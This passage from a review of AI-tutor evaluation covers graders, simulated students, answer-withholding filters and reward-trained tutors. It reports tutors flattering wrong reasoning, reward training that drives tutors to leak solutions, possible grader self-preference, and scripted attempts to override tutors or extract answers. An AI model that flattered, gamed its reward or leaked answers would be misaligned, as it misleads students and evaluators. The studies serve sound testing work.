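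| What the grader looked for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pushing for rigour | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Over-scaffolding, noted by at least one teacher | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Over-scaffolding, noted by two or more teachers | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The 0.93 for scaffolding is less impressive than it looks, because scaffolding was much more common than pushing. If tutors scaffold in 80% of moments, a grader that labels every moment as scaffolding has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

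The last two rows show the same grader answers checked against different standards. The published rates imply that the grader flagged 328 moments as over-scaffolding. At least one teacher had noted over-scaffolding in 236 of them, and two or more had in 117, so requiring two teachers halves the precision. Recall rises because the grader caught a larger share of the moments that two or more teachers had noted (117 of 143) than of those that only one had noted (119 of 202).

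Whether those 119 flags are mistakes depends on how much weight to give one teacher's comment. The teachers wrote about whatever they noticed and weren't asked to check every moment for over-scaffolding, so a teacher's silence is weak evidence that the help was right. The precision of 0.36 is therefore probably an underestimate. No teacher's comment supported the other 92 flags, 28% of the total.

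The grader missed 45% of the pushes for rigour that teachers saw. Zhang and colleagues note that even experienced instructors find rigour hard to identify consistently. They also observed that teachers mentioned what stood out in a moment, while the models described it turn by turn.

The grader probably recognises models' pushes more easily than people's, despite this low recall. With the evaluation-aware prompt, it credited Claude Opus 4.8 with an appropriate push in 83% of the rigour moments, which it could hardly have done if it had missed 45% of the model's pushes. With that prompt, most models asked students to justify their answers several times as often as the human tutors did, and such requests are easy to see in a transcript. If so, the grader undercounts the human tutors' pushes, and part of the models' lead in rigour comes from the grading. Zhang and colleagues validated the grader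 on human tutors, so its accuracy on models' replies remains unmeasured.

Changing the grader would also change the results. On the same held-out moments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36% of the over-scaffolding that at least one teacher had noted, compared with 68% for Opus 4.8. Gemini flagged about 170 moments and Opus flagged 328. With Gemini as the grader, most tutors would probably seem much better at avoiding over-detailed help. Some of the gap between the two graders may come from the prompts, which the researchers developed with an earlier Claude model. A score of 0.90 for avoiding over-scaffolding is hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

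### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An imperfect grader can still give a good estimate of an overall rate if its error rates are known. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that runs the tutor Khanmigo, measures these rates by comparing its graders with human experts. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, report the results for each grader separately:

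| What the grader looks for | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student engages actively instead of asking for the answer | 0.83 | 8% | 17% |
| The tutor gives away the final answer before the student has tried | 0.77 | 3% | 29% |
| The tutor makes or accepts a mathematical error | 0.61 | 5% | 41% |

"False alarms" is the share of cases without the fault that the grader flags, and "misses" is the share of cases with the fault that it overlooks. The mathematics grader did worst, although mathematical errors might seem the easiest fault to define.

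A false-alarm rate of 3% matters a great deal when the fault is rare. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer in 2% of cases. The grader catches 71% of these, which is 1.4% of all cases, and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, which is 2.9%. The reported leakage rate is therefore about 4.4%, and two thirds of the flags are wrong. If a new prompt then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls by only about a sixth, to 3.7%.

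The basic correction works backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

Here the correction gives (4.4 − 3) / 0.68, or about 2%, which matches the true rate. Khan Academy applies a correction based on its graders' false alarms and misses to every result that depends on a model grader. Any such correction may become inaccurate when the tutor changes, because the grader's error rates may change too. If a new version stops stating answers but starts asking questions that do the key step, the grader may miss more than 29% of its leaks, and experts then have to label a fresh sample.

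Mistakes that a grader misses can also be missing from test data built with it. One Khan Academy collection consists of 63 situations in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer. The team found them by running the grader on real conversations and keeping the cases that a human expert confirmed. The expert removed the false alarms but never saw the leaks that the grader had missed. A new model can therefore do well on all 63 and still leak answers in ways that the grader doesn't detect.

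### Graders that share a tutor's habits

MisconceptDialogue cites earlier research showing that language models favour their own outputs. In the last section, GPT-5 found a clear next action in its own replies far more often than a small grader trained on human labels did. Self-preference may explain only part of that gap, because the two graders also differed in other ways.

One way to check whether a model favours its own family when grading is to rescore the same replies with a model from another company. *SIT-Eval* (2026) used Claude to grade tutors against teaching rules written by experts, in conversations about 100 mathematics problems. The top two tutors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with a detailed prompt that included all the rules. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded their conversations, Claude still came first, with 84.3%. Any bias towards the grader's own family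 would have helped Gemini, so this is good evidence that Claude's lead over Gemini wasn't just self-preference. But the check covers only two tutors, and agreement on their order doesn't show that their scores are right.

In TutorMoments, Claude Opus 4.8 was the grader, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for both scaffolding and rigour with the plain prompt, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put Claude first. The Claude tutors led on rigour with the evaluation-aware prompt, and a second grader would be most useful for checking that result.

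Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. A vote among three models, like the one in SafeTutors, can cancel out random slips but not a shared misreading. If all three take "simplify line 4" for a subgoal explanation, they will agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* also describes earlier work on essay scoring and instruction following, where graders agreed more with people when they had representative examples, more context and a separate request for each criterion, and less when the rubrics were more complex.

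Another way to help a grader is to give it an expert's answer for comparison. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the grader scores a reply from 0 to 5 by how well its main teaching points match those in an expert's reply. A different solution counts as correct if it solves the same problem. The expert also scores a set of replies, and a chart of the differences between the expert's and the grader's scores shows where the grader's instructions need changing. This method suits questions that have an answer better than it suits hints, because two good hints may have no content in common and a reply that tells the student everything will include all the expert's points. For the student stuck on J ∨ K, the question "What would you need to know about H to get J from line 3?" would match few points in an expert's full explanation.

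### What software can check by rule

Fixed rules avoid self-preference and give the same result every time. In logic, the tutor's checker can decide whether a suggested step is valid, new and available, so a model grader is unnecessary for this check. Wording is harder to grade with rules, because they can detect only whether a hint has the form of a good one.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared how tutors teach by applying six fixed rules about text and the order of turns to 1,971 transcripts of AI tutoring and 135 of human tutoring. Each rule looks for one teaching move, and a transcript gets the point if the move appears at least once. The models' scores clustered by company, with no overlap between model families. But a tutor that asks for an explanation once in an hour gets the same point as one that asks whenever it would help. Northcutt and colleagues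 acknowledge that the scoring favours longer sessions and wordier tutors, which have more chances to meet each rule. The human tutors also spoke while the models typed, which makes comparisons between them less certain.

*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tutor meant to help a beginner explain a line of Java code without explaining it for them. Each reply has separate fields for a question and an answer, and software rejects any reply with something in the answer field. All the tutor's replies passed, whether it adapted to the student or used one fixed strategy. The software doesn't interpret the question, so a question that gives away the answer would also pass. The paper used a separate model grader to catch such questions.

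The grader gave the adaptive tutor 4.52 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for a version that couldn't see the student's explanation. Two simpler tutors that used the same strategy with every student scored slightly higher, at 4.60 and 4.66. The grader's input included which version had written each reply, which could have influenced its scores. Teaching assistants who scored a sample of the replies without that information also preferred the versions that could see the student's explanation, and found no advantage for the adaptive tutor over the two simpler ones.

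## Tests with simulated students: seeing the solution and checking the hint

A model grader scores the wording of a hint. Researchers can also give the hint to a student and look at the student's next step. If a language model plays the student, they can repeat this thousands of times. In *When Verification Hurts*, Yasir and colleagues used simulated students to test whether a logic tutor gives better feedback when it has the solution, and whether a second model should check the feedback before the student reads it. A language model can try to judge explanations, which the software checker in the group's earlier hint study couldn't do.

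### The same proofs, three set-ups

The simulations start from 516 different unfinished proofs of 32 problems, taken from the logs of the group's logic tutor in a discrete mathematics course in spring 2023. Some contain only the premises, and others also contain up to a dozen derived statements. A model then chooses the next step in place of the students who wrote the proofs.

To mark that step, the researchers built a graph for each problem. Software started from the premises, applied the tutor's rules repeatedly, and recorded each statement it reached along with the rule and earlier statements used to derive it. Counting links in the graph gives the number of steps left at any point. The J ∨ K proof from the first section starts five steps from its conclusion. Deriving F leaves four, so F is the optimal step. Deriving I is valid but still leaves five, and deriving J from H ∨ J isn't valid.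 The software has to stop somewhere because the addition rule alone can produce new statements forever, though Yasir and colleagues call the graph exhaustive.

The simulated student proposes two or three candidate steps, picks one, and names the rule and the statements it used. A model then writes two or three sentences of feedback. If the feedback reports an error, the student gets one more try. The three set-ups differ in what the model writing the feedback sees besides the student's attempt:

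| Set-up | What the model sees | At the start of the J ∨ K proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The optimal next step | "F" |
| Teacher | The step, its rule and the statements it comes from | "Derive F from I ∧ F using simplification" |
| Judge | Everything the Teacher sees, plus the Tutor's feedback, which it improves or replaces | The same, plus the Tutor's reply |

In every set-up, the prompt forbids the model to disclose the step, the rule or the statements. The tests used seven models from 2024 and 2025, and each model played all the roles, so GPT-4.1 tutored GPT-4.1. For each model, the three set-ups shared the same first attempts, and the Judge received the same feedback that the Tutor had given the student. This makes it easy to compare the set-ups, but comparing the models is harder because a stronger model is both a better tutor and a better student.

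### Did checking do harm?

The table shows the percentage of proofs in which the student chose the optimal step, before and after feedback. The last two columns are differences in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Before | After Tutor | After Teacher | After Judge | Judge minus Teacher | Judge minus Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 75.4 | +14.1 | +32.6 |
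| o3 | 24.8 | 48.3 | 61.2 | 75.6 | +14.3 | +27.3 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 56.4 | +14.7 | +18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 39.3 | +4.9 | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.9 | +3.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.0 | 76.6 | 84.3 | 79.8 | −4.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.5 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 73.0 | −5.8 | −1.0 |

Yasir and colleagues conclude that checking feedback helps when it is often wrong and does harm when it is already reliable. They judged reliability by how often the Tutor, given only the next step, worked out which rule produces it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about 85% of the time, and the other models between 25% and 70%. Results were about 14 points higher with the Judge than with the Teacher for GPT-4.1, o3 and Mistral Large, and 4 to 6 points lower for the two reliable models.

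But the Judge was checking the Tutor's feedback. If checking damaged reliable feedback, students should have done clearly worse after the Judge's version than after the Tutor's original. They did 3 points better with DeepSeek-R1 and 1 point worse, or about five proofs, with Gemini.

The paper also reports an average gain of 35 points for the weaker models alongside a loss of about 5 for the stronger ones, but these figures have different baselines. The loss is relative to the Teacher, while the gain appears to be relative to the student's score before any feedback.

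The Teacher's lead over the Judge for the two strong models is unlikely to be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the Judge succeeded on 17 proofs where the Teacher failed, and the totals imply that the Teacher succeeded on about 40 where the Judge failed. A strong model given the solution did better when it wrote its own feedback than when it repaired feedback written without the solution. Part of the lead may come from the Teacher giving away more of the solution. Experts rated its feedback the most revealing of the three, and the Judge was prompted to replace any reply that gave away the solution.

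Another trial doesn't fit the paper's rule either. In it, the Judge checked the Teacher's feedback. That feedback was most successful with DeepSeek-R1, so by the rule DeepSeek-R1 should have been the most likely to get worse. Instead, it improved by 4 points, while the other models stayed level or got worse.

Checking the first reply helped a lot when the model that wrote it often got the logic wrong, but made little difference when the model was stronger. Llama was an exception. Its Tutor found the right rule least often of all, yet the Judge beat the Teacher by only 5 points, probably because a checker built on the same model has the same gaps.

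### Four ways the feedback failed

Three experts who had taught the subject rated samples of the feedback, and Yasir and colleagues describe four failures.

The Tutor often repeated the student's error. One student correctly chose ¬S as the next step but proposed to derive it by simplifying S → D. Simplification applies only to "and" statements. The correct rule is modus tollens, which says that if S implies D and D is false, then S is false. The Tutor, which had been given ¬S but not the rule, also chose simplification and praised the student's "excellent reasoning".

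That reply also approved a correct step that the student had reached by wrong reasoning, and this can happen without an echo. A tutor that compares only the student's result with the expected one will approve the step, and the student will take the false rule into the next proof.

The Judge rejected the Tutor's reply and told the student that simplification doesn't work on a conditional. It then suggested rewriting S → D in a form better suited to simplification. No such form exists, since simplification needs an "and" and S → D becomes ¬S ∨ D, which is an "or". The paper presents this exchange as a success for checking. In a better example, the student and the Tutor both said a step used disjunctive syllogism when it used modus ponens, and the Judge asked which rule applied to the two statements the student had used.

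Revealing too early was mainly a fault of the Teacher. In the paper's example, the solution combined S → D with ¬D to get ¬S. The Teacher's feedback named both statements, so it gave away the hardest part of the choice. The feedback was also wrong, since it named the wrong rule and asked the student to derive ¬D, which was already a premise.

The Judge typically failed by over-specifying. When a strong model's Tutor had already written usable feedback, the Judge sometimes replaced it with a reply tied to the one derivation in its prompt, and the experts found the replacement harder to act on than the original. This is the most direct evidence that checking can damage good feedback, but it is limited. According to the paper's limitations section, experts reviewed ten replies per model, while the appendix describes ten per set-up and forty in all. On a scale of 1 to 3, changing one rating in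 a set of ten moves the average by at least 0.1. The raters were also co-authors who had worked on the tutoring system, although they didn't know which model had written each reply.

### Why the score rewards giving the step away

Yasir and colleagues call the rise in accuracy after feedback a "learning gain". But the student answers the same question twice, so feedback that contains the answer is the surest way to get a correct second attempt.

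Suppose a student starts the J ∨ K proof by trying to derive J straight from H ∨ J. One tutor replies, "Use simplification on I ∧ F." The student answers F, and the hint counts as a success. Another tutor gives a better hint by asking, "What would you need to know about H to get J?" The student answers ¬H, which is the key to the proof. But the hint counts as a failure, because ¬H is three steps away and the graph marks it as an invalid next step.

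The accuracy figures in the table also don't distinguish useful guidance from disclosure. GPT-4.1's students did 18 points better with the Teacher than with the Tutor. Some may have understood the rule from a clearer explanation, while others may have copied a step that the Teacher revealed. A second proof without feedback would help distinguish these cases, because a copied F wouldn't help with it.

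### A limit that moved with the model

The paper also reports a "universal" ceiling, with no set-up working reliably once a step's complexity exceeds 4 or 5. The complexity score rises with the number of logical symbols in the new statement and with how deeply they are nested.

The main evidence is a table of proofs in which, according to its caption, feedback hurt the student, but its counts don't measure harm. For GPT-4.1 with the Tutor, the table lists 295 of 516 proofs. That is 57.2%, exactly the share the student still got wrong after feedback, and the student had already gotten many of them wrong before feedback. The table does show that the complexity of the remaining failures depended on the model. It averaged 3.6 for Llama with the Judge and 6.1 for DeepSeek-R1 with the Teacher.

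So the limit rose with the model's ability, and the figure of 4 to 5 is a poor guide to what a tutor built on a current model could handle.

### Valid detours and approved errors

In May 2026, Yasir and colleagues published a companion benchmark, *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, with the same 516 proofs, seven models and three set-ups. It measures how well the tutor judges whether a student's step is optimal, wrong, or a valid detour, which follows from the rules but doesn't shorten the proof. Of about 3,600 simulated steps, 1,189 were optimal, 816 were valid detours and 1,619 were wrong. The March study's accuracy score doesn't distinguish detours from errors.

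Every model recognised optimal steps almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.94. This was easy, because the prompt always included the optimal step and the model only had to notice a match. The other steps required it to reason about the student's logic:

| Model | Valid detours judged wrong (%) | Wrong steps judged valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| o3 | 40.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7 | 28.3 |
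| Mistral Large | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1 | 6.5 |

If a tutor sorted these steps at random, its error rates for the two types would add up to about 100, whether it tended to approve or reject them. Llama rejected nearly everything, and its rates add up to 97.6, so it could hardly tell a detour from an error. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite bias and approved most wrong steps. GPT-4.1 did best, with a total of 67.3, but still misjudged about a third of the steps of each type.

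Either mistake leads to a bad hint. The student who rewrote the first premise of the J ∨ K proof had taken a valid detour, and a tutor that calls the line wrong teaches the student to distrust a sound rule. Conversely, one simulated student claimed that B → ¬N is the contrapositive of ¬B → ¬N, when the contrapositive is N → B. The Teacher congratulated the student on recognising it, even though it had the full derivation of the next step.

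Seeing more of the solution barely changed how well GPT-4.1 judged students' steps. Its F1 for identifying wrong steps was 0.42 as the Tutor, 0.40 as the Teacher and 0.41 as the Judge. In the March study, its students' accuracy rose from 43% to 61% to 75% across the same three set-ups. If GPT-4.1 didn't get better at judging steps, much of that gain probably came from solution content in its replies.

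Two raters also scored 100 replies from each set-up. The replies scored lowest on identifying the error precisely and on giving the student something to act on, and even a correct diagnosis often came with vague feedback. The newer models in the truss study were much better at finding a planted error, but that study didn't test valid detours.

### What a simulated student can stand for

The student in these two studies is a language model prompted to act as an undergraduate and give the single best next step. The prompt doesn't limit what the model knows, so it answers as well as it can. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks simulated students by how explicitly the designer specifies the learner's knowledge. The highest level uses a knowledge state fitted to records of real learners. The lowest level, where the logic student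 belongs, leaves that knowledge unspecified.

One advantage of the logic models is that they avoided the "competence paradox" that Yuan and colleagues describe, in which a capable model has to play a beginner although it can't unlearn what it knows. The logic models didn't have to pretend, because they often couldn't find the best step. Their mistakes were real, though they were a model's rather than a student's. The May paper says that these mistakes resembled common errors in the tutor's logs, such as misapplied rules, but gives no figures. A current model would make fewer mistakes, so researchers would have to tell it to act less able and would face the paradox again.

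In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, such as 82 − 25 = 63, which comes from always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The simulated student then received one of three kinds of feedback: a hint about the actual misconception, a hint about a different one, or only the information that the answer was wrong. A real student with a firm misconception should mostly need the right hint. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself after 96%, 94% and 93% of these replies, respectively. Do and colleagues score selectivity as the correction rate after the right hint minus the average of the other two rates, which is about 0.02 here. A perfectly selective student would score 1. Stronger models were less selective, apparently because they solved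 the problem again. Training the simulators on examples of selective behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56.

The logic studies have no condition in which the student is told only that the step is wrong, so some of the gains after feedback may come from a second try. The effect of a second try is probably smaller than in arithmetic, since the logic models had failed on their own the first time, but the studies don't measure its size.

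Real pupils also talk differently from simulated ones and make different mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took recorded mathematics chats between pupils and human tutors and had models write the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same one only about 2% of the time. Small models trained on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also correct too often, and even with a real chat as an example it wrote about 11 words per message, compared with the pupils' four. A tutor that does well with such a student has therefore been tested on one who is unusually articulate and rarely stays confused.

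Simulated opinions about feedback are not much more reliable. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, compared models' ratings with those of 321 Japanese high-school pupils who had received feedback on biology questions. GPT-5 ranked the types of feedback by average rating fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. For individual pupils, many models' correlations were only about 0.1, and the best, achieved when the model was given examples of the pupil's earlier ratings, was 0.48. The models also overrated highly detailed feedback, so a designer who relied on them could end up with hints that are too detailed.

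Small samples add to the problem. In *BEAGLE* (2026), simulated students solved 50% of their problems with a plain language-model tutor and 40% with one that adjusted its hints to estimates of the student's knowledge. Each tutor had only ten attempts, so the difference was one problem.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that researchers should validate a simulated student for its intended use. A simulated student that predicts which questions are hard may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by questioning. One used to compare hints must change its behaviour after each hint as a real student would, and the logic studies didn't test whether theirs did.

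Researchers can still use simulated students to find faults in tutors. They can have different tutors respond to the same mistake, collect thousands of replies, and check them for false statements, errors the tutor approved, and steps it gave away. Simulated students can also help measure how much a hint gives away. If a simulated student finds the right step far more often after a hint than after being told only that it was wrong, the hint contains much of the answer. A high score would then be a bad sign if the tutor was supposed to withhold the answer.

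Simulators are improving, but they don't yet remove the need for real students. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one learner's records and tests it on records held out of training. However, it measures the simulator's response to a tutor by whether the simulator reaches the corrected answer. The paper leaves it to controlled studies with real students to test whether that particular learner would have reached the same answer after the same guidance.

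## Prompting, filtering and training a tutor to hold back

Researchers have tried changing tutors' prompts, filtering their output and changing what training rewards, mostly without real students. These changes can help show why a tutor helps too much. If a better prompt fixes the problem, the model already had the skill and only needed the instruction. If software still has to block much of what the model writes, the instruction wasn't enough. If changing what training rewards can produce or remove the problem, the reward is probably one of its causes.

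### A prompt that states the rubric

TutorMoments compares a plain prompt with an evaluation-aware prompt that states the rubric. In October 2026 Macina and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 moments while testing a tutor of their own. Gemini 3.7 Flash played the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading. In the table, the score before each arrow is from the plain prompt and the score after it is from the evaluation-aware prompt.

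| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigour | Avoiding over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gave too much help in a third of the replays with the plain prompt, compared with 3% when the prompt included the rubric.

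The scores depend on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues had measured the same model's rigour at 0.21 and 0.83 with a different grader and simulated student, but both studies found a large jump.

These scores overstate the benefit of prompting, because the better prompt describes what the grader looks for. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt on people instead, in the field of data visualisation. They first studied transcripts in which 12 practitioners had each discussed a chart with a human expert and with ChatGPT. ChatGPT demonstrated a solution 73 times and the experts 23 times. The experts also gave partial support, such as a hint or a principle, 32 times and asked people to put their reasoning into words 15 times, while ChatGPT never did either.

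Ahn and colleagues then wrote a prompt based partly on what the experts did, and 24 people tried it on their own charts alongside an ordinary chatbot. The new prompt drew out more reasoning, and participants found it more engaging, though it took more effort. Those who were still exploring or building a design strongly preferred it, while some who were evaluating a chart preferred the ordinary chatbot's directness. The study didn't test whether anyone learned more.

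Prompts are harder to rely on over a long project. Polygence, which sells one-to-one tutoring for student research projects, spent months in 2024 prompting GPT-4 to act as a project mentor. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) reports that the prompts grew to 500 to 1,000 words and that GPT-4 couldn't follow all the instructions at once. Shorter prompts for each stage worked better, but even simple requests, such as varying the number of questions or avoiding a wall of text, had inconsistent effects. By early 2025 the company had concluded that prompting wasn't enough. Two of the three authors work for Polygence and were presenting a tutor trained on its sessions, so they had an interest in this conclusion, and every model they tried is now old.

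### Study modes

ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode are consumer versions of a tutor that holds back. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), the team behind ChatGPT admits that students can use the standard version as an "answer machine". Study mode is a form of prompting, since it adds instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and scientists. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what works.

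OpenAI has also run a randomised study, reported in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience, some using one of two versions of study mode and the others using ordinary resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time.

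This is evidence that study mode can prepare students for one exam better than searching the web does. It doesn't show that holding back was the reason, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Students with a chatbot that explained everything might have done as well on the exam, or better.

Independent tests are scarcer. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) notes that nobody had yet evaluated such modes systematically in live classrooms. Perczel and colleagues tried all three by hand in 2025, in dozens of conversations on subjects from quadratic equations to Latin and black holes. ChatGPT still gave away answers with little prompting. When a student was confused, Gemini and Claude reworded the question or explained it again, and made little effort to find out what had confused them. All three spent almost no time checking what the student already knew, and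 tended to offer multiple-choice options instead of asking open questions.

The test was informal, with no counts or blind ratings, and the companies have since released newer models. The complaint about Gemini and Claude is still worth taking seriously, because a tutor that says too much can, when prompted not to give answers, say too little to help a confused student, as happened with the vague programming hints.

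### A ceiling set outside the model

When a tutor is only prompted to hold back, the model still determines how much each reply reveals. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses in which ordinary code controls this instead, using a ladder of eight rungs, H0 to H7. The examples below are for a student whose function should find the largest number in an array but starts with `max = 0`, so it fails when every number is negative.

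| Rung | What the tutor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "That's a frustrating bug. Let's keep going." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "The function has to work for any array, including one with only negative numbers." |
| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | "Look again at the slide on setting up a variable before a loop." |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What is `max` before the loop reads the first number?" |
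| H4 | Describe the approach in words, without code | "Begin with a value that is really in the array, then compare the others with it." |
| H5 | Work through an example on a different problem | Code that finds the shortest word in a list |
| H6 | Give pseudocode with the key lines blank | "Set max to ____. For each number larger than max, ____." |
| H7 | Show the full solution | The corrected function |

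For each message, the code sets the highest rung the tutor may use. It looks up the student's mastery of the topic and sets a higher limit for weak students than for strong ones. During an exam the limit drops almost to zero, and only the instructor can allow H7. The code doesn't read the student's messages, so a student can't raise the limit by arguing. Pasting in code does raise a low limit to H4, because a small separate model flags messages that contain code, but H4 allows no code in the reply.

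The language model then writes a reply within that limit. A fixed program removes anything that looks like solution code, and a second model checks risky replies. If a reply fails that check, the tutor rewrites it once. If the new version still contains solution code, the student gets a prewritten pointer instead.

Pisan tested this on four scripted characters: an honest student who was stuck, one who kept demanding the code, one who claimed a teaching assistant had approved it, and one who tried to override the tutor's instructions. Each run had about two dozen messages. In the first run, the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests, and only about 77% of the replies to the other characters stayed within the ceiling.

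Each fix exposed a subtler kind of over-detailed help. Early on, the tutor gave fragments of code, such as the first line of a function. Once a stricter filter removed these, the tutor named the exact bug in words, telling the student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than". A filter that looks for code can't catch that sentence, even though it leaves the student only one symbol to change. Some of the early failures occurred because the limit on help was too strict for honest students with a bug, so the checking model sent back help they needed.

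In the last run, no reply to an honest request needed revision and no reply to the others went over the ceiling. But zero failures in 24 messages is compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%, and Pisan had adjusted the system on the same kind of scripts. No students took part. An H2 hint can also stay under the ceiling without being helpful.

### A gate for every reply

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes a system that limits what a tutor's reply can reveal at the point where the reply is sent. Before each reply, the software picks one of five "disclosure contracts". The strictest allows only a request for the student's next step. The others allow a subgoal, a general concept, the name of a procedure, or a full worked answer. A worked answer also needs authorisation for that problem from the instructor, an accessibility plan or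 the platform's policy. In 100 test cases, the system accepted all 60 legitimate requests and rejected all 40 that relied on a student's claim or on an authorisation that didn't match.

The gate compares the reply with the contract. A rule-based checker looks for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and deciding operations, and a language model can read the whole conversation as a second check. If the reply fails, the student gets a prewritten text for that contract instead.

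Kadir ran the gate on 599 replies that Gemini 3.5 had already written, so the only difference was the filter. Three Gemini models voted on whether each reply leaked and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 2.

| Tutor | Replies replaced | Leaks by majority vote | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict gate | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tutoring prompt, no gate | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

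The strict gate removed every leak the panel had found, but it let through only 18 of the model's own replies, so in effect the student had a template-based tutor, much like the systems that came before language models. The last row shows a different model, so it isn't a fair test of the prompt against the gate. But that model had about a tenth as many leaks as Gemini 3.5 without a gate and was almost as helpful.

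A finding of "no leaks" also depends on who judges the conversations. In a second trial with 480 scripted attempts to extract an answer, a majority vote of three models found leaks in 42 conversations before filtering and 8 after it. Three people then rated a sample of the filtered and unfiltered conversations. They found leaks in 32 of 117 unfiltered conversations and 16 of 119 filtered ones, or about one in seven. The models had caught only about a tenth of the leaks that most of the human raters saw. Filtering reduced leakage by both measures, but the raters also found the filtered conversations less helpful, by half to three quarters of a point out of five.

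Kadir reports that an early version of the rule-based checker did badly on 200 test cases. A revised version classified all 200 correctly but caught none of the leaks in a fresh set that encoded the answer in new ways. This failure on new cases is a warning for Pisan's results too. Students who press for the answer can still get it from another chatbot, if not from the filtered tutor, and Neagu and colleagues found that students in real use often bypass a tutor's guidance.

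Filters can limit over-detailed help whatever its cause, but they don't improve the model's judgement. When a reply fails the filter, the student gets text the designer prepared in advance, which can't be tailored much to the student's work.

### Rewarding the student's success

Training changes the model itself, for example by having it imitate human tutors. Perczel and colleagues trained a model on Polygence's recorded sessions and report that it doubled the share of talking done by a simulated student. But a model that imitates people also learns their habits, and Macina and colleagues point out that the human tutors in TutorMoments used about 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem together with the student.

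The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the tutor practises on a simulated student and training makes its high-scoring behaviour more likely. The difficulty is choosing the score. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B played the student. After each dialogue, the student tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view, and a model grader decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful. The method goes by the name TutorRL, and its reward is

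reward = share of correct attempts − λ (only if the grader rejects the dialogue)

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose. Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets the student to 100%, and one that guides gets the student to 60%. With a penalty of 0.25, telling earns 0.75 and guiding earns 0.60, so training favours telling. With a penalty of 0.5, telling earns only 0.50 and guiding wins.

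The table shows what happened on 500 new problems. The middle column is how much the student's success rate rose after the dialogue.

| Tutor | Rise in success (points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
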